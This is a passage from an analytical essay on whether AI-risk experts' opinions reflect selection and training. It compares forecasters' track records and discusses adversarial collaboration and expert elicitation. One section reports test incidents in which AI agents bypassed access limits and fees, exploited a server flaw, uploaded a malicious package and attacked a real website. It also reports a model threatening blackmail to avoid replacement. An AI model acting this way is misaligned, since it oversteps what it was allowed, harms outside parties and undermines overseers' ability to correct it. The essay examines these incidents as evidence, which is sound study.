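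The example also assumes that specialists learn nothing after they join. Real specialists run experiments and read each other's work, and if the danger were imaginary, some would presumably notice and leave, though it is hard to guess how many. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed philosophers of religion, who also often enter their field with strong convictions. De Cruz concluded that upbringing and education definitely influence their views, and tentatively concluded that this should worry us.

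### Arguments and late converts

None of this arithmetic applies to the specialists' arguments, because a good argument is as strong as it would be if a sceptic had thought of it. Thorstad could challenge the theorem about power-seeking agents without asking why its authors went into AI safety, and so can anyone else who can follow it. Selection does affect how many arguments there are. If a hundred people look for reasons to worry and five look for reasons not to, the first group will find more, even if the second group is right. So the number of arguments for catastrophe is weak evidence of the risk.

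The example also doesn't fit people who became worried long after choosing their careers. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them almost instantly, which people can't do. Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them to heart, and changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

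Hinton and Bengio had the same training before and after they changed their minds, so it can't explain the change. They also had little to gain from concluding that their life's work might be a disaster. Hinton did leave Google at 75, when a job is easier to give up than at 35. Bengio now has a professional interest in the danger, because he leads an organisation that works on safer AI, but he acquired that interest after he changed his mind.

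In those years they learned mainly that AI was improving faster than they had expected. They could learn little from ChatGPT about whether a superhuman system would turn against people. Their testimony is therefore better evidence that very powerful AI could come soon than that it would be fatal. People who changed their minds are also easier to remember than those who didn't, such as LeCun, who saw the same progress and remained unworried.

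### Trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed publicly that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested this and found otherwise, he accused them of fraud. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the necessary evidence or skills.

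Pauling's case is easy because cancer treatment clearly belongs to medicine. Ballantyne is more interested in "hybridized" questions, which people can answer well only by combining several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, we need palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is at least as mixed a question. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems acquire goals, but economists know more about why companies would deploy a risky system, and political scientists know more about whether a government would stop them. By this standard, nearly everyone who is confident about p(doom), whether they put it at 99% or 0.01%, is trespassing on other people's fields.

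Trespassers can defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed, and uses psychology to answer the last one. In one study, researchers gave children ordinary mathematical problems and a strange one that asked for the age of a ship's captain whose cargo was 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters of the children gave a number. One boy who had answered 36 explained that this was what you do in problems like that.

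Some p(doom) figures may be answers of this kind. People who are used to estimating quantities will give an estimate when surveyed, even if they have nothing to base it on.

Skills sometimes carry over, though. In another study, historians and high school students had to explain a battle in the American Revolution from inconsistent documents. The specialists in American history did best, but the other historians did better than the students. So an AI researcher's views on how governments would handle AI may be worth more than a random person's, but less than those of somebody who studies governments.

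Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field, or to be confident only about questions within their own. Experts can also make conditional claims. A machine-learning researcher could say how a type of system would probably behave if a company released it without safeguards, and leave it to others to forecast whether a company would do that. Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests at least never doing it alone.

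Levy and Varley are more forgiving in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer. The economics writer Noah Smith asks a more basic question in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, which is who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If specialists draw them, they can exclude critics as well as cranks.

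### The wrong experts

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws one such boundary in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), where he argues that people who cite unworried AI researchers are citing the wrong experts. Most of these researchers specialise in subjects such as computer vision, and building AI is different from making it safe. He says an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits.

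This is a fair point, and Ballantyne would agree that skill in computer vision doesn't automatically transfer. But people who design emergency exits can learn from thousands of real fires. AI safety researchers can study how today's systems misbehave, but they have never seen the catastrophe they are trying to prevent. And if safety is a separate specialty, expertise in it doesn't make them experts on companies and governments either.

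Restricting the debate to safety researchers would also leave us with the people whose agreement is the weakest evidence. Yampolskiy defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and says this consensus is broad, both in the safety community and beyond it. In the invented example, more than nine in ten specialists are worried even when there's nothing to worry about, so we would expect a consensus among them whether or not the danger is real. The thousands of people outside the safety community who have signed open letters are better evidence. Yampolskiy accepts that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for existing ones, and calls people who doubt the risk from future systems "skeptics" rather than "deniers".

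Yampolskiy also makes a debunking argument. He says AI researchers and their employers depend on being allowed to develop AI freely, so they find it hard to accept that their product might be unsafe, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. That may well be true of some executives, but in Grace's survey, ordinary researchers in industry gave the same median estimate as those in universities.

In a longer survey with nearly the same title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". This classification assumes that the sceptics are mistaken, so it can't show whether they are. The introduction also promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy later say that they can't in good faith comment on whether a sceptic's argument has an ulterior motive. Critics make the same kind of argument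 against the existential-risk community.

### Applying the charge to the critics

Sociologists of science noticed this problem long ago. In 1976 David Bloor, a colleague of MacKenzie's at Edinburgh, proposed four rules for studying scientific knowledge, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* summarises. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and use the same kinds of cause for both. Their explanations must also apply to sociology itself, a requirement known as reflexivity.

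If the same kinds of cause produce true and false beliefs, finding a social cause for a belief can't show that it is false. So a critic who follows Bloor can't argue that AI researchers must be wrong because their training led them to fear catastrophe. Bloor's rules also apply to the critic, so nobody can refute a sociologist just by pointing out that sociologists tend to find social causes.

Experts do tend to find risks that match their training. STS scholars study power and governance, and they find that the neglected problems in AI are power and governance. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, is unusually open about how his work influences his views. He is an artist who works with AI glitches, and he says this experience is part of why he sees the machine as fragile and "hopelessly stupid". Because his work involves making AI fail, he sees it fail often. AI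 systems have become far more capable since he wrote, so his description now fits them poorly. His complaint that talk of runaway AI distracts from the power of AI companies doesn't depend on that description, and may still be right.

Economists often expect gradual adjustment because they have models of how workers and companies adapt to new machines. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average saving on each. This method may suit ordinary automation, but no realistic figures could make it produce a catastrophe. Economists can use other models, though, and some have included extinction in their growth equations.

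Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and wars. Humanity has survived for about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that natural disasters such as asteroid strikes are unlikely to kill us all this century. Base rates are much less useful for a technology that nobody has ever had, because forecasters have to use their own judgement to choose which past events are similar enough to count.

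### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a fuller alternative to the catastrophe scenario in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use them. They argue that even if the inventions come quickly, companies need years to reorganise their work, and regulators and caution slow adoption most where mistakes would be dangerous. People therefore have time to notice problems and stay in control. They regard catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence as speculative, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than adopt drastic policies to prevent that one.

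A simple version of the charge can't explain this view. Narayanan and Kapoor had the same kind of training as many of the people who fear a catastrophe, yet they draw heavily on the economic history of technology. But they had also spent years exposing AI products that didn't work and had written a book called *AI Snake Oil*. A determined critic could argue that this is why they expect AI to be less dramatic than its makers predict.

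Dismissing Narayanan and Kapoor's view because of their careers would be as unfair as dismissing Yudkowsky's because he has spent his life worrying about AI. It is more useful to ask whether AI resembles electricity. Electricity spread slowly because factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, and AI also has to fit into existing organisations. But electricity couldn't pursue goals or help design its successor, as AI might. If AI systems can do much of the work of adopting AI, history is a poor guide to how long people will have to react. Narayanan and Kapoor have answers to this, which readers can judge without knowing anything about either man's career.

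### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three rival groups together, using one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people who fear extinction. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents those who want to speed up AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised communities, represents critical scholars of AI.

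The three texts disagree about almost everything. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants affected communities to take part in research and be able to refuse harmful technology. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three are deterministic, because each describes a future that will follow almost inevitably unless people adopt its remedy.

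This is more even-handed than most work on the subject, because it treats optimists and critical scholars the same way as pessimists. But a single text can't represent a whole group, and MIRI is far more pessimistic than most people who worry about AI. "Determinism" also seems the wrong word for some of what they found. A doctor who says that a patient will die without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and MIRI's claim is conditional in the same way. MIRI may be wrong about AI, just as the doctor may be wrong about the infection, but we would have to examine the evidence to find out.

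Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend pragmatism. They want governments to record the harm that AI actually does, test policies on a small scale, and involve the public. They answer several objections to this approach, but don't analyse their own text as they analyse the others. They too warn of a bad outcome, in which rigid stories hinder good governance, unless people adopt their remedy. That remedy is largely better government, and one of them works in a department of government.

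The most serious objection they consider is that pragmatists would learn about a catastrophe only when it was too late. They reply that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, and that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They then concede that it's unclear whether the comparison holds for AI, but they don't pursue the question, even though their dispute with MIRI is largely about it.

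### Does the charge cancel out?

If everybody's opinion reflects their background, we could ignore the opinions and consider only the arguments. That wouldn't make the risk zero. We would still have to estimate it from the evidence and arguments, and people would disagree about that too. A critic who thinks the chance is negligible needs reasons, just as MIRI does.

The charge doesn't count equally against everyone, because people entered these groups in different ways. It counts most when someone cites as evidence the agreement among people who chose their work because they already feared an AI catastrophe. It should count about as much against people who have built careers on saying that AI is overrated. STS scholars and economists mostly chose their subjects for reasons unrelated to extinction, so their views on it are less likely to explain why they entered their fields, though they may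 still overlook dangers that their methods can't handle. Ordinary AI researchers probably fall in between, since someone terrified of AI might well have chosen other work.

Superforecasters are the only one of these groups selected for accuracy. Selection by opinion can still affect who remains in the group, because forecasters who became convinced that AI would kill everyone might quit to work on preventing it, leaving the less worried ones behind. Still, choosing people for their accuracy is better than choosing them for their opinions, provided that accuracy about next year's events is related to accuracy about AI.

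## Whose forecasts about AI have held up?

The 2022 tournament on existential risk was partly meant to test whether people who predict the next few years well also agree about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the participants' forecasts.

### Fast AI and slow hydrogen

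Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the reading of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

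| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This record modestly favours the experts, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving unusually quickly, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

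The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 600,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters expected 320,000 tonnes, and the machines captured about 10,000.

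In both fields, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. On climate, this may be because people who work on carbon capture hear about every pilot plant and planned factory, while superforecasters start from how rarely such plans succeed. If specialists generally forecast this way, we should expect AI researchers to predict more change than outsiders do, but we can't tell from that alone which group will be closer to the truth.

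Six results in two fields are too few to establish a habit. The subjects also differ, since a laboratory can raise a test score by releasing a better model, whereas cheap hydrogen requires factories, cheap electricity and customers. The climate experts were too hopeful rather than too alarmed, because cheap hydrogen and carbon capture would make climate change less harmful. If specialists overrate something about their own field, it may be the pace of progress rather than the danger.

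Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and the first rule gets all of those right. It would also correctly predict that humans won't go extinct in every year before they do, so its success here is little evidence about extinction. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to give more weight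 to a group's median p(doom) than to any one famous person's.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge the long-range estimates, but the correlations between them were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants didn't differ noticeably in their views about the risks up to 2100. So neither the superforecasters' good record elsewhere nor the AI specialists' better results on AI tests shows which group's estimate of extinction from AI is better, the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3%.

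A link might still appear later. Participants differed so little in accuracy that a weak link would have been hard to detect, and three years is a short time. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Surprised by progress

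AI has advanced a lot since those questions closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Todd may be inclined towards this conclusion because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk. But many of the numbers are easy to check, and several count against his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel, and AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised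 revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies.

Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids flow in September 2026. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds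 of other important open problems.

Few people who gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040 can have expected one the following year, though their answer did allow for 2026. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Marcus may still be right that AI won't kill everyone, but he badly misjudged what it could do in mathematics.

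These results count against the view that working on AI makes people exaggerate what it can do. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey had published at leading conferences, and their median date seems to have been nearly three decades too late. Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so an average across experts hides a lot of disagreement.

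AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The paper discusses whether the researchers were learning from progress or following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2061 date was more than forty years away when they gave it, so habit can't be the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on its panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

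The insiders look much worse on a different set of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

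This is a tiny sample, and people remember bold predictions partly because they failed. Some of the predictions may also have been early rather than wrong. Todd says that when company leaders predicted something within six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months. Hinton's mistake is more relevant to the charge, because he knew a great deal about how computers recognise images but much less about what radiologists do or how hospitals change. Ballantyne would call that trespassing, and here it led an AI expert to expect too much of AI.

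### How the worried forecasters did

None of these comparisons separates people who fear a catastrophe from people who don't, though a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, comes closer. Starting in late 2024, it collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

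| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

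The survey's respondents forecast the test results well, though they were a little lucky with FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones. People who answered before the announcement guessed too low and those who answered afterwards guessed slightly too high, so the overall median fell between the two.

They were much worse at predicting how the world would react. They predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI remarks that overestimating public concern looks a bit like what economists accuse technologists of, overestimating the importance of their own technology. Underestimating revenue is the opposite mistake. When forecasters gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, it did so about 87% of the time on SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58% of the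 time on revenue.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's official ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecaster thought the ratings for hacking and acting autonomously would probably rise from low to medium, and they did. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it rose too. Many had doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help. Epoch AI mentions an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated this help, so the biologists underestimated a danger in their own field. However, OpenAI's rating is a company's judgement, not an observed attack, and in the randomised laboratory trial AI helped novices only slightly.

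The survey had too few unworried people to show whether worried people forecast better. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the AI tests as those who expected it later. Two people closely involved with AI risk did well. Ajeya Cotra came third, although she found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for the tests and much too low for revenue. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

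That organisation is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, compared its first months with events. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. For example, they had expected a SWE-Bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction.

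To their credit, the *AI 2027* team found that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. They graded their predictions without numbers more generously. For instance, they judged a passage about agents taking instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams to be right in spirit, though they didn't think people used agents that way very much. By October 2026, Todd estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But these assessments concern only the early chapters, and nobody can yet grade the superintelligence and the deaths that come later.

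### Agents that work around restrictions

People who worry about AI also predicted particular kinds of misbehaviour, some of which we can now look for. In 2016 Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which warns, for example, that a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. The general worry was that a capable system would complete its task in ways its designers didn't want.

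Ten years later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes something similar. Its AI model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server. It bypassed a token or a fee restricting access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

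Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than some earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had made a similar disclosure. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

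The details can make it sound as if the models did what the exercise asked and the people who set it up made the mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Claude was told during the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access. Believing this, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

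That explanation is incomplete. When Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm and still took offensive actions. But the models in these incidents only tried to solve the exercises, and sometimes tried to stop. They didn't coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow.

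The safety community was right that capable agents would push past limits to finish a task. But the incidents don't show an AI with ambitions of its own, which the standard catastrophe scenario also needs. A security engineer with no opinion about superintelligence might have predicted them too, since programs trained to complete tasks often do so in unwelcome ways. An observation supports a theory most strongly when rival theories would make it surprising, and someone who sees AI as normal technology needn't be surprised by a badly configured test.

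Some apparent confirmations may not be independent of the predictions. In an invented scenario in 2025, Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic now believes this behavior came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that's right, the model learned how a threatened AI is expected to behave from decades of science fiction, and perhaps from some of the warnings themselves.

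Instrumental convergence implies that a system would resist replacement because staying on helps it reach its goals. A model that resists because it is copying a familiar story behaves as predicted but for a different reason, so its behavior is weaker evidence for the theory. A model that resorts to blackmail in imitation of villains could still do plenty of damage if it had enough power. But the behavior may be easier to fix, and Anthropic says newer models no longer act this way.

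### Fake images and lost jobs

Many critics of the extinction story said that AI's real harms would be more ordinary, such as abusive images and lost jobs. They were clearly right about the images. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subjects' consent. By 2023 making such pictures took little skill. In Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, schoolboys used an app to make fake nude pictures of about twenty local girls, and a court later gave 15 children a year's probation.

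It's hard to give the critics much credit for forecasting this, however, since it was already happening when most of them wrote. Like the toxicologists who studied nanotubes, they had something to observe. Fake images were already harming people, which is a good reason to act on them, but describing present harms accurately doesn't show how well someone can judge future ones.

Job losses were more of a prediction, and so far the evidence for them is weak. Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. AI may be affecting people starting their careers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a low share of new hires at the 15 biggest technology companies have a year's experience or less. The median expert on its panel expects the share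 to stay low, and some panelists named AI as a cause. But that is their opinion, and technology companies had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, including higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic.

AI has advanced rapidly while the economy has stayed fairly normal, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt inventions slowly. It also fits Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, although most of the ten years that estimate covers are still to come. Revenue from AI fits their view less well, because it has grown much faster than nearly everyone predicted. By Todd's count, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, though adoption has still been slow compared with AI's progress on tests.

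Critics' and worriers' views on jobs also overlap. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected public concern to rise sharply thought AI's effect on the job market would cause the rise. These respondents and the critics may both turn out to be right, but neither group has a clear success yet.

### From faster AI to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of what will happen then. To see how much the first matters, suppose a superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the tournament, because she saw a 50% chance that AI would become far more capable than people and a 0.76% chance that it would kill everyone if it did. If the progress of the past two years convinced her that such AI was certain to arrive, her estimate would double to 0.76%, still only about a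 quarter of the AI specialists' 3%.

Those numbers are invented, but they show that someone can admit being completely wrong about the pace of AI and still disagree with the specialists about the risk. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether very capable AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics score provides little evidence on either question.

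She might have to raise the second number too. If AI improves faster than she expected, companies have less time to test each model and governments less time to write rules. But some recent experience could lower that number. AI has become better than most experts at some kinds of work without seizing power, which counts against the idea that a system would become dangerous as soon as it reached roughly that level. It hardly counts against people who expect the danger to begin later, when AI could run its own factories or evade any attempt to switch it off, because they wouldn't have expected AI to seize power yet either.

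Small incidents aren't a simple guide to large ones either. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The panel that investigated BP's refineries found that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that the plants were safe. Workers were slipping and cutting themselves less often, but explosions have different causes, so this was little evidence that one had become less likely. An AI that gets around a download limit may likewise have little in common with one that could take over a country, and a year without such incidents wouldn't prove that nothing worse was coming.

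Incidents would be more informative if they involved behaviour that the catastrophe theory predicts and its rivals don't. A configuration error would be a much less plausible explanation if an agent knew it was acting in the real world, pursued something nobody had asked for, and hid this from the people trying to correct it. Anthropic's models partly met the first condition when they attacked systems they thought might be real, but they stuck to the task and left the evidence where investigators could find it.

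## Can risk be assessed in ways that depend less on who is asked?

People who disagree about AI can at least work out in advance which events would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to do this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results.

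### Opponents who worked together

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven in the "concerned" group were all domain experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous wouldn't count.

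The concerned group's median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's small drop was only partly due to persuasion. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The groups stayed far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

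The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates a lot. At least half of the people in each group had a question about as informative as these two examples from the institute:

| | Estimate now | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
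| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present estimate. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should already have lowered it.

A question can matter to both sides without bringing their estimates of the risk closer together. If both sides give an event the same probability, finding out whether it happens can't narrow the gap between those estimates on average, whatever each side would conclude from it. They also need to disagree about how likely the event is, so that the outcome surprises one side more than the other.

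One of the best shared questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. People might still argue about the question's wording. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant renting servers from several companies or breaking into secure ones, which would be much harder.

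The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest, and much of their disagreement was about timing. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of disasters, such as AI halving the population or making people miserable, and the sceptics gave 30%, though nobody has a record of accuracy for forecasts that long.

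The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics generally thought the world was more resilient.

The concerned experts' most informative questions were mainly about alignment, which fits the charge that experts see danger in terms of their own field. The sceptics' most informative questions were mainly about lethal technologies and AI caught seeking power. But the institute chose people for their opinions, and almost all the sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were domain experts. We can't separate the effects of training and opinion without more specialists who are sceptical and some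 superforecasters who are concerned.

The project clarified the disagreement but resolved very little of it. This may matter less for policy than it seems, because many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### Interviewing experts carefully

Most surveys of AI researchers ask for a probability and accept the answers as given. Expert elicitation is slower. An interviewer helps each expert express what they know as a range of possible values with probabilities attached. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has used the method to study climate change and the cost of reactors, discusses when it makes sense in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014).

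Morgan's talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* illustrates the method with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. Morgan first asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks if it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers an hour-long trip that made him miss his flight, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. In real interviews, a junior colleague who has just reviewed the research often sits in to mention studies that contradict the expert's answer.

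Experts are usually too confident. For more than two decades, the official margin of error for the speed of light didn't include the value physicists accept today. If physicists can be that overconfident about something they can measure, a narrow range for p(doom) deserves little trust.

Morgan also says that experts in some subjects know a great deal but have little basis for predictions, especially where the outcome depends on how people and societies behave. An AI catastrophe would depend on companies and governments as well as machines, so by this test it's a poor subject for elicitation. Experts could more reasonably estimate parts of the problem, such as how often a particular kind of model would evade a particular kind of monitoring.

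Morgan chooses experts to cover every major view in a field, rather than to represent its members in proportion. He generally prefers to show the whole range of their answers instead of combining them, because the average of two very different theories may be a number nobody believes. In the tournament, combined forecasts were more accurate than individual ones, which seems to conflict with his approach. But averaging helps most when people make different mistakes about the same thing, and less when half of them expect a superhuman AI to behave like an invading species and the other half expect it to behave like electricity.

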